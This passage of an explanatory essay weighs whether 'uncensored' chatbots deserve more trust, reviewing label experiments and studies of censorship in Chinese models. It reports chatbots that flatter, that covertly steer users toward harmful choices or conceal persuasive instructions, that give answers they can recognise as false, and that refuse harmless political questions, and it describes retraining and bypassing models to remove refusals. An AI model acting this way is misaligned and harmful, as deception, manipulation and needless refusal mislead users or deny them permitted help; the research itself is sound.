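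Worchel and colleagues explain the main result by reactance, the theory that people who lose a freedom try to restore it. The students could not hear the speech, but they could still adopt its position. The censor's reasons seemed to matter little. Students who followed the liked, expert censor thought no better of its reasons than the other students did, yet they reacted in nearly the opposite way. This suggests that a company could explain its filters sensibly and still make the missing answers more attractive. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, explanations raised satisfaction with infrequent refusals from 1.23 to 1.91, but users who are less annoyed by a refusal may still wonder what the answer was.

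An earlier experiment more closely resembles using an uncensored model. In 1973, as Worchel and colleagues recount, Worchel and Arnold told some students that a group had censored a speech but that the experimenter would play it anyway. Once their freedom to hear it was restored, the students' opinions no longer all moved in the same direction. Those who disliked the censor agreed more with the speech than students who knew nothing of the censorship, and those who liked the censor agreed less.

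An uncensored model similarly overrides the censor by offering an answer that other companies block. If people react as those students did, the label's effect will depend on what they think of those companies. A user who believes that large technology companies suppress conservative opinions will lean towards the uncensored answer, while one who thinks the filters are sensible will lean away from it. An experiment that averaged their responses might find no effect even though both users had reacted to the label.

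The comparison is imperfect, however, because the students knew exactly which opinion the censor had suppressed, whereas a chatbot's refusal seldom reveals the answer it withholds, and the word "uncensored" on a website doesn't refer to any particular opinion. The effect should therefore be strongest when users already have an idea of what is being hidden, for example that vaccines are more dangerous than doctors admit. A model that tells them so supplies the answer they had begun to favour. Even then, a user could come to agree with that one opinion without trusting the model about anything else, and the experiments measured agreement with a message, not trust in its source. They also used small groups of students at one university half a century ago, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to what would happen with chatbots today.

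### Why breaking norms can look authentic

Uncensored models often swear, insult people or say things that people avoid in polite company. Hahl, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2018), in *The Authentic Appeal of the Lying Demagogue*, studied why voters sometimes see a politician who does this and also lies as authentic. They invented a college election about a ban on alcohol and assigned each participant to one candidate's side through a sham personality test. The candidate who opposed the ban cast doubt on research linking alcohol to sexual assault. In one version he said, correctly, that no peer-reviewed journal had published the research. In the other he made the same claim, but participants had just read that a journal had published it, so they could see that he was lying. In that version he also accused the researchers of having "a radical feminist agenda".

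The candidate's own supporters found him more authentic when he lied only if they had a grievance. In the first experiment, which had 424 participants, some read that his rival, who came from the group already in power, had ignored a student's request for help and that the position brought useful career connections. On a seven-point scale, the candidate's supporters in this group rated his authenticity 5.61 when he lied and 3.68 when he told the truth. Others read that the rival had gone out of his way to help the student, and the candidate's supporters in that group rated him 3.46 when he lied and 4.46 when he told the truth. The rival's supporters never found the liar more authentic.

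A second experiment, with 400 participants, used a different grievance, that the college was favouring newcomers over an established group. Lying again raised the candidate's score among aggrieved supporters, but only from 4.71 to 5.22. Hahl and colleagues argue that such supporters treat the lie as a protest, because a candidate who breaks rules the establishment cares about shows that he isn't trying to please it.

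The lesson for chatbots applies only to users who believe that the companies behind mainstream chatbots treat people like them unfairly. To everyone else, a chatbot that lies and insults people should seem less authentic than a polite one. Even aggrieved supporters did not admire the liar more in every way. In the first experiment, they rated him slightly less considerate when he lied (3.07) than when he did not (3.36).

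A bigger difficulty is that people can find a speaker authentic without believing him. The experiment worked only because participants could tell that the candidate was lying. Hahl and colleagues also surveyed voters after the 2016 presidential election and found that most of Donald Trump's supporters did not believe his claim that the Chinese had invented the concept of climate change, but still considered him highly authentic. Some fans of a rude chatbot may likewise enjoy its defiance without relying on its claims. But chatbot users often ask because they don't know the answer, so they can't discount a falsehood as those voters did. The experiments don't show whether finding a chatbot authentic would make these users more likely to believe the falsehood.

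Research on ordinary conversation gives a simpler reason for trusting blunt speakers, which is that they seem to mean what they say. Rosenblum, Schroeder and Gino (2019), in *Tell It Like It Is*, found that politically incorrect language made people seem more authentic but colder. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, reports that the effect was strongest among conservatives who shared the speaker's attitudes. Blunt speakers also appeared more convinced of their beliefs, and this impression was at least partly mistaken. In debates, people thought politically correct partners were easier to persuade, but the partners reported being equally persuaded whichever kind of language they used.

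The paper can reasonably count as evidence, although journals have retracted other papers by its third author, the behavioural scientist Francesca Gino. Both of her co-authors state on Many Co-Authors, a website that records where the data in Gino's joint papers came from, that she did not collect data for any of the studies. One of them, Juliana Schroeder, adds that Gino did not analyse the data either, and that an internal audit located the raw data for every study. The audit found two reporting errors, neither of which changed the statistical significance of the results, and the journal published a correction in March 2024. The co-authors carried out the audit themselves, but they have posted the data for others to check.

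A person who says something offensive risks losing friends or a job, so a listener may reasonably infer that the speaker means it. A chatbot faces no such risk, and its developers can make it blunt by instructing it to, so users don't have the same reason to take its bluntness as a sign of honesty.

### When bluntness is a good sign

People who trust blunt speakers can answer that bluntness often shows that someone isn't holding back. According to Hahl and colleagues, a norm-breaker's claim to speak for silenced people becomes more credible when both people are actually hiding opinions that the norms forbid and the speaker is willing to lose the establishment's acceptance. The first condition means there is something to reveal, and the second makes the revelation hard to fake.

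A small calculation shows why the cost matters. Suppose that half of all speakers are candid and half are holding something back, and that bluntness can cost people their jobs. Perhaps 40% of the candid speakers are blunt anyway, but only 5% of the others. Then

share of blunt speakers who are candid = 40 ÷ (40 + 5) = 89%

Now suppose that bluntness attracts customers instead. If 90% of candid speakers and 80% of the others adopt it, then 90 ÷ (90 + 80), or 53%, of blunt speakers are candid. A listener learns almost nothing from a speaker's bluntness, since 50% of all speakers are candid. The numbers are invented, but the conclusion holds whenever speakers with something to hide adopt bluntness nearly as often as candid ones do.

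A chatbot's answers are better evidence of honesty when they hurt the company behind it. A company that sells an uncensored model usually gains from bluntness because its customers are paying for it, so insults aimed at journalists or politicians are weak evidence that the model isn't withholding information. If a chatbot readily describes its owner's lawsuits and failed products, contradicts what most of its paying users believe, or discusses subjects that its developer's own government forbids, its makers have probably not tuned it to protect their interests on those subjects.

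Users can also compare models on a particular subject. If one model gives a detailed account of an event and another declines to discuss it, the first is more willing to talk about that event, even if its tone is polite. The user learns little from this about whether the first model leaves things out elsewhere, and nothing about whether its account is correct. The only way to find out if it is correct is to check some of the details against another source. Participants in *I'm Not Sure, But…* were more inclined to do this when the AI admitted that it might be wrong.

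## The view that the label changes little

The label "uncensored" may have little effect on what users believe. Users may hardly notice how a company describes its chatbot, or they may notice and still judge its answers as they would have anyway. People who defend extra trust in uncensored models and people who call that trust misplaced both assume that the label does affect belief.

No published experiment appears to have told people that a chatbot was "uncensored", "unfiltered" or "censored" and then measured their trust or reliance. But researchers have tested other labels without changing the chatbot itself, for instance by telling people that it was an AI, that it was Chinese, that it tended to flatter, or that someone had instructed it to persuade them. Most of these experiments measured how far a conversation moved people's opinions, not how often people accepted wrong answers, so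 they are better evidence of whether labels matter at all than of whether labels cause over-trust.

### Labels that made little difference

The simplest label tells people they are talking to a machine. The European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to tell users this since August 2026. In the week before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested such a label on 1,500 British adults. Each participant talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. Participants who saw no label moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, and those who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label moved 13.1. The experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction, so it is good evidence that the label did little.

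Of the participants who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it. But at least 98% of people in every group, labelled or not, said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI, so those who saw the label learned nothing new from it. Similarly, someone who sought out an uncensored chatbot and pays for it every month may learn nothing from seeing the word "uncensored" again at the top of the screen, and it probably won't change how they read the answers. The label could matter more to a newcomer who is seeing the word for the first time.

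Even a warning that contains new information can have little effect. In October 2023, researchers in Germany showed 508 adults a conversation in which a fictional chatbot, ChatAI, correctly answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half the participants also read a disclaimer saying that nobody knew the chatbot's data sources and that the quality of its answers might suffer. The disclaimer did not significantly change how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. It lowered ratings of the chatbot's objectivity, but by less than the minimum the researchers had set in advance for a meaningful effect. More than half the participants failed a question about what they had read about the data sources, but excluding them did not change the results.

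On the researchers' measure, the relationship between people's general opinion of chatbots and their trust in ChatAI was nearly eight times as strong as the disclaimer's effect. A sceptic would expect this if people's trust mostly reflects opinions they already held. However, participants reported their attitudes after reading the conversation, so it may have influenced their answers.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested a warning about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with users. Each of the 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's actions as justified. Some saw a banner above the conversation warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". Others saw this warning with an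 added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being, a banner saying only that the chatbot was an AI, or no banner.

The basic sycophancy warning lowered participants' moral trust, which covers qualities such as sincerity, by *d* = −0.18. This statistic, Cohen's *d*, expresses the difference between two groups in a form that researchers can compare across different rating scales:

*d* = (average with the label − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

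The standard deviation measures how widely individual ratings spread around their average. A *d* of zero means the groups have the same average, and a negative *d* here means the label lowered the rating. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of −0.18 means that about 55% of the time, a randomly chosen person who saw no warning would rate the chatbot higher than a randomly chosen person who saw one, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect.

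Participants who saw the warning were about as convinced that they had been in the right in their conflicts as those who didn't (*d* = −0.08, which could be chance), and they were not measurably more willing to apologise or make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a sycophantic chatbot without reducing its influence. Their figures don't quite establish this, because the margin of error for the warning's effect on participants' belief that they were right runs from −0.19 to 0.03. The warning may have reduced that belief by as much as it reduced moral trust, or not at all.

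One explanation the researchers suggest is that flattery works through feelings. Participants who saw the warning felt just as understood and validated as those who did not. An uncensored chatbot that tells a suspicious user he was right all along may win him over in the same way. The seller's label would then matter less than the chatbot's agreement with him. This is a guess, since the experiment concerned personal quarrels and not factual claims.

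A label that names a chatbot's country may come closer to "censored". Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, had 403 American adults debate a chatbot introduced either as the American "DiscoveryAI" or as the Chinese "ZhengheAI". Some participants presumably associated a Chinese chatbot with state censorship, although the introduction apparently didn't mention it. Before the debate, participants assigned to the Chinese chatbot had less human-like trust in it, the sort people place in a person, but just as much trust in how well it worked. The label had no reliable effect on how far the debate moved participants' opinions. With roughly 200 people per label, though, a simple comparison can reliably detect only a *d* of about 0.28 or more, so the study could easily have missed a smaller effect.

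### Warnings that changed what people believed

In the British experiment, a third group saw the "AI-generated" label together with the chatbot's instructions. The instructions named the policy the chatbot would argue for and its method of persuasion, and told it to hide that it was trying to persuade. This group moved only 6.3 points towards the chatbot's position, about half as far as the other groups (*d* = 0.25 for the reduction). Its members argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. The researchers estimated that the disclosure reduced persuasion on all 60 policies. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't say which part of the disclosure mattered most, and an instruction to hide something would probably put most readers on their guard.

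A much vaguer warning had a similar effect in the United States. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments in which 3,208 people discussed political questions with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. Some participants first read that language models can "have motives beyond just providing accurate information" and may present only one side of an issue. The warnings cut the change in people's opinions by 48%. In one experiment, also telling some participants which side the chatbot would take had no measurable added effect, so suspecting a motive was apparently enough, even without knowing what it was.

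The general warning lowered trust in generative AI as a whole by only 0.8 points out of 100, a difference that could be chance. In the sycophancy experiment, which asked about trust in a particular chatbot, trust ratings fell but the chatbot's influence did not measurably change. Although the two trust questions differed, a test of the word "uncensored" that measured only trust could miss a change in what people believe.

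Sellers of uncensored models often say that mainstream chatbots are politically biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested whether that accusation makes a mainstream chatbot less persuasive. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control has the benefits its supporters expect. ChatGPT, instructed to remain truthful, argued against one of these beliefs. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the party they opposed. Those given a stronger version also saw a photograph of Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, with a politician from that party.

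The stronger accusation of bias reduced persuasion by 28%. Without any message, 34.4% of participants completely abandoned the mistaken belief, compared with 22.1% of those who read that ChatGPT was biased against their side. Another group read that AI models had a bias in no particular direction, which their makers were trying to correct. ChatGPT persuaded this group significantly more than those who read that it favoured their opponents. The accusation was about as effective with Democrats as with Republicans. Participants who read it did not lose interest in the conversation, and those who saw the stronger version wrote and argued more.

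In this case, suspicion made people less likely to accept a correction, which is under-reliance on a mainstream chatbot rather than over-reliance on an uncensored one. A user who stops believing ChatGPT might turn to an uncensored rival, but might equally become warier of every chatbot. The experiment slightly supports the second possibility, because the stronger message also lowered people's trust in AI chatbots generally to provide reliable information (*d* = −0.10).

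The largest effects come from an experiment that did much more than attach a label. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 Americans sought advice from a chatbot that was secretly steering them towards a harmful choice. For example, it might recommend high-risk investments to someone who asked about managing money. For about half the participants, a program called DISARM interrupted after the chatbot's third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. The program then marked manipulative replies as they appeared, and participants could click to see which words it had flagged and why.

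Participants rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with the statement that the chatbot had good intentions. The average was 5.02 without the program and 3.51 with it, and the standard deviation was about 1.80, so

*d* = (3.51 − 5.02) ÷ 1.80 = −0.84

By this measure, the effect is more than four times as large as the sycophancy warning's effect on moral trust. A randomly chosen person without the program would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person with it about 72% of the time. The program also reduced how far people's beliefs moved towards the chatbot's goal, from 15.3 points out of 100 to 3.3. Their stated intention to act on the advice fell less sharply (*d* = −0.52) than their belief in the chatbot's good intentions.

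These results show that what people learn about a chatbot's motives can matter a great deal. But the program's accusations were true, appeared during the conversation and identified particular sentences that users could reread. A one-word label on a website is unlikely to have nearly as much effect.

Labels can also affect true and false statements differently. Researchers in China showed 433 people eight AI-written posts about food safety and disease, in the style of the social network Weibo. Half the posts were true and half were false. The survey software randomly added a red notice that an AI had generated the post. The notice lowered the credibility of the true posts by about 0.2 on a five-point scale and raised the credibility of the false ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suggest that people think of machines as objective, which makes a false claim sound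 more factual, but expect a human expert to explain real science. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and eight posts are a small sample of what people read online.

If the pattern is real, a label could lead people to accept more errors and reject more correct answers without changing their average trust. A sceptic who looked only at that average would miss the over-trust.

### Judging by the answers

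If labels matter little, people must be judging chatbots by something else, most obviously the quality of their answers. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) varied the answers and gave participants no label describing the model's openness or motives. They showed 148 IBM employees short biographies that ChatGPT had written about little-known people. On average, 43% of the factual statements in the original biographies were wrong. Each participant saw one of five versions, with a link to the person's Wikipedia page, and then judged whether particular statements were correct.

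| Version of the biographies | Trust, out of 5 | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.22 | 78% |
| Wrong parts highlighted | 3.23 | 66% |
| Accurate parts highlighted | 3.31 | 78% |
| Wrong parts removed | 3.87 | 86% |
| Wrong parts made vague | 3.87 | 90% |

Participants trusted the model more when the researchers removed or blurred its errors, but not when they highlighted them. Participants also judged statements better with the errors removed or blurred than with the errors highlighted, although the improvement over the unchanged biographies could be due to chance.

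Readers could see that something was missing from the version with removals, because dots in square brackets marked each gap. The vague version had no such marks and said, for instance, that a man moved to another country in the 1950s, where the original said that he moved to Paris in 1950. Readers had no obvious way to know that this text had been filtered, yet they trusted it as much as the version with visible gaps. So a model can gain trust through filtering that its users don't notice, and it doesn't have to appear to tell them everything.

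That trust was reasonable, because the filtering made the biographies more accurate. Human checkers had identified the errors beforehand, and the researchers removed or blurred only those. A company that quietly blurred true but embarrassing statements about itself might earn just as much trust without deserving it, at least until someone checked its answers against another source. Do and Geyer did not test this kind of filtering, which is what people who want uncensored models complain about. The participants also had no second model to compare.

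### Whether "uncensored" is a claim about motive

Much of the sceptic's case rests on labels that identify what a chatbot is. "Uncensored" suggests something about the motives of the people behind it, that nobody has shaped its answers to protect a company or promote a cause. If users understand it that way, the British result for the "AI-generated" label is a poor guide to its effect. The instructions that halved persuasion in the same experiment would be a closer comparison, as would the message that ChatGPT favoured the other party.

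Even so, those disclosures gave people a reason for suspicion, whereas "uncensored" is supposed to reassure them. People seem to accept good news about a chatbot's motives more readily than bad news. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) told each of 310 people that a mental-health chatbot was caring, had no motives or was manipulative. Those who thought it was caring rated it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of the people who were told the chatbot was caring believed it, but only 44% of those who were told it was manipulative did.

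However, the experiment did not give every participant the same answers. People who believed the chatbot was caring wrote to it more warmly, and it replied more warmly, so some of their higher ratings may reflect a better conversation. Participants were also rating how helpful the chatbot seemed as a companion, which is largely a matter of impression. They might have given lower ratings if they had been checking its answers about tax law.

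Who makes the claim also matters. The participants in all these experiments heard about the chatbot from researchers, who had nothing to sell them. Someone who reads "uncensored" in an advertisement knows the seller wants their money and may trust the word less for that reason. They might trust it more if they heard it from a friend, or from a commentator whose politics they share.

If the label "uncensored" has about as small an effect as the sycophancy warning, only a large experiment would detect it. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 700 people for each version of their banner to detect a *d* of 0.15. Comparing "uncensored" with "filtered" using groups of the same size would require about 1,400 people, and a null result from a smaller experiment would be weak evidence that the label has no effect.

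Such an experiment could still miss part of the label's effect, because researchers normally assign each participant a chatbot, whereas people outside the laboratory choose their own. In the sycophancy experiment, the warning made people say they were less likely to return to the chatbot (*d* = −0.15), even though it did not measurably reduce the influence of the advice they had already received. "Uncensored" might instead attract people to a chatbot without making any single answer more convincing. The sceptic would then be right about how people read the answers, but the label would still lead them to get more of their information from a model whose accuracy they had not checked.

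## Whether filtering makes models say false things

Some filtered models give false answers because of their filtering, and the best evidence comes from China. Rules in force there since August 2023 require companies to keep their models from producing content that subverts the socialist system, encourages separatism or harms "the nation's image". The rules are public, so users who suspect these models of hiding something can read the motive for themselves.

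### Refusals, omissions and fabrications

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that censors had removed from Chinese social media.

When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% (ChatGLM) and 60% (BaiChuan) of the time, and DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time, and the one that refused most often was a version of Meta's Llama 2 called "Llama2-uncensored". The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu excluded the refusals.

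Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it left out the key parts of the correct one. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to say that she is a journalist and that she was arrested. By this measure, the American models' answers were completely inaccurate 6% to 10% of the time, and the Chinese models' from about 8% (BaiChuan) to 22% (DeepSeek). BaiChuan, the Chinese model with the lowest rate, also refused most often. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but one would expect this result if refusals sometimes replace false answers.

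The inaccurate answers took several forms. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one model disputed the question, replying that no official information in China identified him as an activist. An answer about internet censorship said that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law" and didn't mention the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. Another model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. The last answer may be an ordinary hallucination, since Pan and Xu note that a model with little information about a subject can also get it completely wrong. Censorship could still be the underlying cause if censors had removed Liu from the model's training text.

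Chinese models might also do worse because they are weaker or serve a different market. To check this, Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions on subjects covered by the Chinese search engine Baidu. The gap in refusals was much smaller on these questions, and the two groups' answers were about equally long. General weakness should have affected these answers too. The models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the language mattered less than where the model came from. These results make censorship a likelier explanation than poor engineering, though Pan and Xu caution that they only observed the models at particular times and can't establish that regulation caused the difference.

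### DeepSeek's reasoning and its answers

DeepSeek's R1 model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so researchers can compare the two. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked it in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from an archive of censored articles. On 12 topics (1.9%) it returned an error message or nothing. On another 72 (about 11%) its reasoning contained words from the topic but its final answer contained none of them. Neither problem occurred with 20 comparison topics unrelated to Chinese politics.

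The 1.9% is far lower than Pan and Xu's 36% for DeepSeek, but Qiu and colleagues used broader topics, including education and technology, and counted only errors and blanks as open refusals. They would have counted an apology that didn't name the topic among the 72, so some of those answers may be refusals that a user would easily recognise rather than hidden omissions.

Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and compared V3's answers with R1's. R1's answers more often lacked words such as "transparency", "government" and "data". On general topics, they more often contained "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. The added words are weak evidence of propaganda, since "innovation" is also common in company reports. Some of the missing words, such as "objective" and "dimension", may come from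 notes on how to write the answer, which V3 copied from the reasoning and R1 left out.

*R1dacted* (2025) gives a better idea of what R1's users see. It collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored, most of them based on Reddit and Twitter posts. R1 openly refused only 2.7% of them and gave the rest stock answers that didn't properly address the question. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes two such replies. Asked twice why Zhang Zhan was in prison, DeepSeek gave nearly identical answers about China's "independent judiciary" and the dangers of disinformation. Neither mentioned her name or that she was a journalist who had documented the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan.

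### What the censored models know

A model that gives a false answer may not know the true one. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues examined this possibility in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), using two Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They wrote 960 questions on 12 subjects, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs, and tested the models on 90 that Qwen3-32B had answered especially badly. To judge the answers, they compiled more than 1,500 facts from the replies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and had a Google model check them.

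| | GPT-4.1 mini | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that contradicted at least one fact | 3.9% | 36.6% | 45.4% |
| Refusals | 0% | 6.4% | 17.6% |
| Facts mentioned in an average reply | 82.0% | 44.9% | 14.1% |

These figures overstate how often the Qwen models give false answers about China, because the researchers chose questions that produced falsehoods rather than refusals. GPT-4.1 mini also had an advantage, since the facts came from its own replies. Even so, the gap of about 33 percentage points between it and Qwen3-32B suggests that filtering can make a third of a model's answers false on some subjects.

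The models had evidently learned many of the facts they denied, because they sometimes answered the same questions correctly. Casademunt and colleagues also trained the smaller model on examples of honest behaviour unrelated to China. Over ten attempts at each question, the share of facts it got right rose from 26% to 73%. The training examples didn't contain those facts, so the model must already have learned them.

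The larger model could also recognise many of its own falsehoods. When the researchers presented its answers as another model's work, it flagged 81% of the untruthful ones and 8% of the truthful ones. Giving answers it can recognise as false is closer to lying than an ordinary hallucination is, whether or not a model can hold a belief.

The researchers tried to get truthful answers through simple instructions, further training and changes to the models' internal workings. Most methods helped, but none removed every false answer. The most effective method for Qwen3-32B still left falsehoods in 16.9% of replies. For DeepSeek-R1, the best method cut the share from 37.6% to 5.6%, not far above GPT-4.1 mini's 3.9%. Reducing refusals was not enough by itself. An edit to the smaller Qwen model nearly eliminated refusals, but the share of its replies containing a falsehood rose to 57.8%.

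### R1 1776, a model retrained to answer

In early 2025 the American AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to remove Chinese censorship. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, experts identified about 300 censored topics, and Perplexity built a program to recognise text about them. It used the program to find 40,000 relevant prompts, then trained the model on selected answers. In an example from eWeek, both models were asked how Taiwanese independence might affect the share price of the chip company Nvidia. The original model avoided the financial question and repeated China's claim to Taiwan, while R1 1776 gave a financial analysis that covered possible Chinese retaliation through export bans, tariffs or cyberattacks.

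On its description page for *R1 1776*, Perplexity promises "unbiased, accurate, and factual information". Human and AI judges examined the model's replies to more than 1,000 sensitive prompts to see how often it evaded the question or gave a sanitised answer. Separate tests found that it was as good at mathematics and reasoning as the original. But none of the tests described on the page measured whether its answers about China were correct.

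In *R1dacted*, outside researchers compared the accuracy of R1 1776 with that of the original R1. R1 1776 answered all 10,030 English prompts without any of the censorship they were looking for. For 600 of the prompts, they asked two OpenAI models whether R1 1776 or the original R1 had given the more factually accurate answer. One chose the original's answer 58% of the time and the other 62.5%. In one case, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy that he signed but didn't write.

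The researchers bypassed the original model's censorship to obtain its answers, so the judges never saw its usual stock replies. The comparison therefore suggests that retraining made the model somewhat less accurate than it could have been, but not that users would have been better off with the censored model. It also gives no error rate, because the judges had to choose a winner even if both answers were good or both were bad.

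The retraining also did not work equally well in every language. A tester known as xlr8harder sent several models 50 politically sensitive requests, and R1 1776 refused many of those written in Chinese, according to BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds*. A user who relied on the English results would overestimate how open the model was. R1 1776 still gives the best support for trusting an "uncensored" label because it had a definite list of censored topics, but the label was a better guide to whether the model would answer than to whether its answers were accurate.

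### Withholding and misleading

Most refusals in American chatbots concern dangerous requests rather than forbidden history, so the Chinese evidence applies only partly to them. A user whose chatbot declines to explain how to make a nerve agent has learned nothing false and knows that the answer is missing. A user who reads that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist gets no warning that anything is wrong. Silent omission falls between these cases. Each sentence about China's judiciary might be defensible, but a reader who doesn't know that Zhang Zhan was a journalist will misunderstand why she is in prison.

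The two kinds of filtering also have different aims. A state that censors its history usually wants people to believe another version of events, whereas a company that blocks instructions for making weapons only needs to keep its chatbot from providing them. The company gains nothing if people believe something false about weapons.

Open refusals can still mislead users. ChatGLM sometimes refused by saying that, as an AI assistant, it could only provide objective information. Users could see that it had declined, but the reason was misleading because the withheld facts were objective. To refuse truthfully, the model would have to say that its developer doesn't allow it to discuss the subject.

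Newer versions of a model can also mislead users more often even as they refuse fewer questions. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, collected 21,708 replies from nine models that can interpret images, asking about politically sensitive photographs and, in some tests, about people and events by name. Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals fell from 9.0% to 4.6%, while replies that promoted the Chinese government's account rose from 4.8% to 33.0%. In such replies, models described tanks in Beijing as a "military parade" and a detention facility as a vocational training centre.

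Yang and colleagues call a refusal "an honest signal" because it shows users where the model's limits are. Someone who judged the Qwen models by how rarely they refused would have wrongly thought the newest much more open than the oldest. Users could make the same mistake with any model advertised as rarely declining questions.

The exact percentages are less certain than the direction of change. The later Qwen models were somewhat larger, and the newest had a different design, so a change in censorship policy may not explain the whole increase. An AI judge labelled the replies, and human experts who checked 200 of them often disagreed with each other about what counted as promoting the official account. The judge missed more than half of the replies that most of the experts flagged, which suggests the true rates are higher.

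### Whether safety training can mislead too

People who distrust American chatbots can reply that safety training and state censorship use the same techniques. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that governments or companies could use these techniques to quietly turn models from sources of information into "normative gatekeepers". Even well-meant training could have a similar effect. For instance, GPT-5's partial answer about fireworks would have silently omitted the specifics if the model had not said it was withholding them.

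Noels and colleagues asked 14 models, including several American ones, about political figures and looked for refusals and omissions. Google's Gemini openly refused more often with its default safety filters on, particularly about people from the United States and other developed countries. The researchers counted an omission when a model left out an accusation or achievement that at least 80% of the models mentioned. For 310 figures from developed countries outside the United States, most models mentioned an alleged crime, and GPT-4o left it out for 9% of them. Anthropic's Claude had one of the higher omission rates, but it also wrote shorter answers, which leave things out even when a model hasn't been trained to hide them.

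In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate caution about danger from caution about politics. They reduced each of 3,600 politically sensitive prompts to a mild question that asked only whether the model could answer questions about the topics involved. They counted a refusal as censorship, since the question asked for nothing harmful. Most of the seven models they tested refused some of these questions. This is good evidence that models can be too cautious about politics, but the researchers counted only open refusals, so it doesn't show that the models misled anyone.

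A model can also be cautious about politics without favouring a particular government. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models with 50 factual claims critical of China, such as the claim that the military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied with 83% of the requests involving these claims, compared with 70% of those involving harmless political claims. It seems to have been wary of politics generally, without giving China special protection.

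The best evidence for the distrustful view comes from Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions. The board tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and, according to Fortune (2026), found them more than twice as likely to refuse to criticise a government if its country restricts political speech. Each refusal may be honest, but someone who asks for criticism of several governments will get less of it about the more repressive ones. A user who saw only the answers, and not the refusals, could easily conclude that those governments deserved less criticism.

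American models can also repeat a foreign government's views without safety training that teaches them to. Fortune describes research in *Nature* that found Chinese state media in AI models' training data and showed it can influence their answers about China. GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Removing these models' refusals would probably not change that.

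## Whether removing refusals makes answers more accurate

Suppose someone puts 100 questions to a filtered model. It declines 20 and gets 90% of the other 80 right. An uncensored copy does equally well on those 80 but also answers the other 20, getting 60% of them right. In this invented example, the copy gives more true answers (84 rather than 72) and twice as many false ones (16 rather than 8).

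| | Filtered model | Uncensored copy |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | 72 | 84 |
| False answers | 8 | 16 |
| Refusals | 20 | 0 |
| Share of answers that are true | 90% | 84% |

The copy adds 12 true answers and 8 false ones, so users are worse off if a false answer does more than 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5 times as much harm as a true answer does good. They might accept the extra false answers for film trivia, but not when asking which medicines are safe to combine.

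The copy's weak answers to the 20 questions also look like all its others, so anyone who expects them to be 90% accurate will believe too many of them. People who use the filtered model get no help with those questions, but they can expect 90% accuracy whenever it answers.

It is uncertain how accurate real models are on questions they used to decline, and whether removing the refusals changes their other answers. Researchers have mostly measured the effect on other answers.

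### Declining from caution and declining from ignorance

The 60% in the example depends on why the original model declined to answer. A model that refuses to discuss poisons may have learned plenty of chemistry, and its answers about poisons could be as accurate as its other answers. But models also decline questions because they lack the information to answer them, and a model that answers those anyway is probably guessing. Ideally, someone removing refusals would leave the second kind in place.

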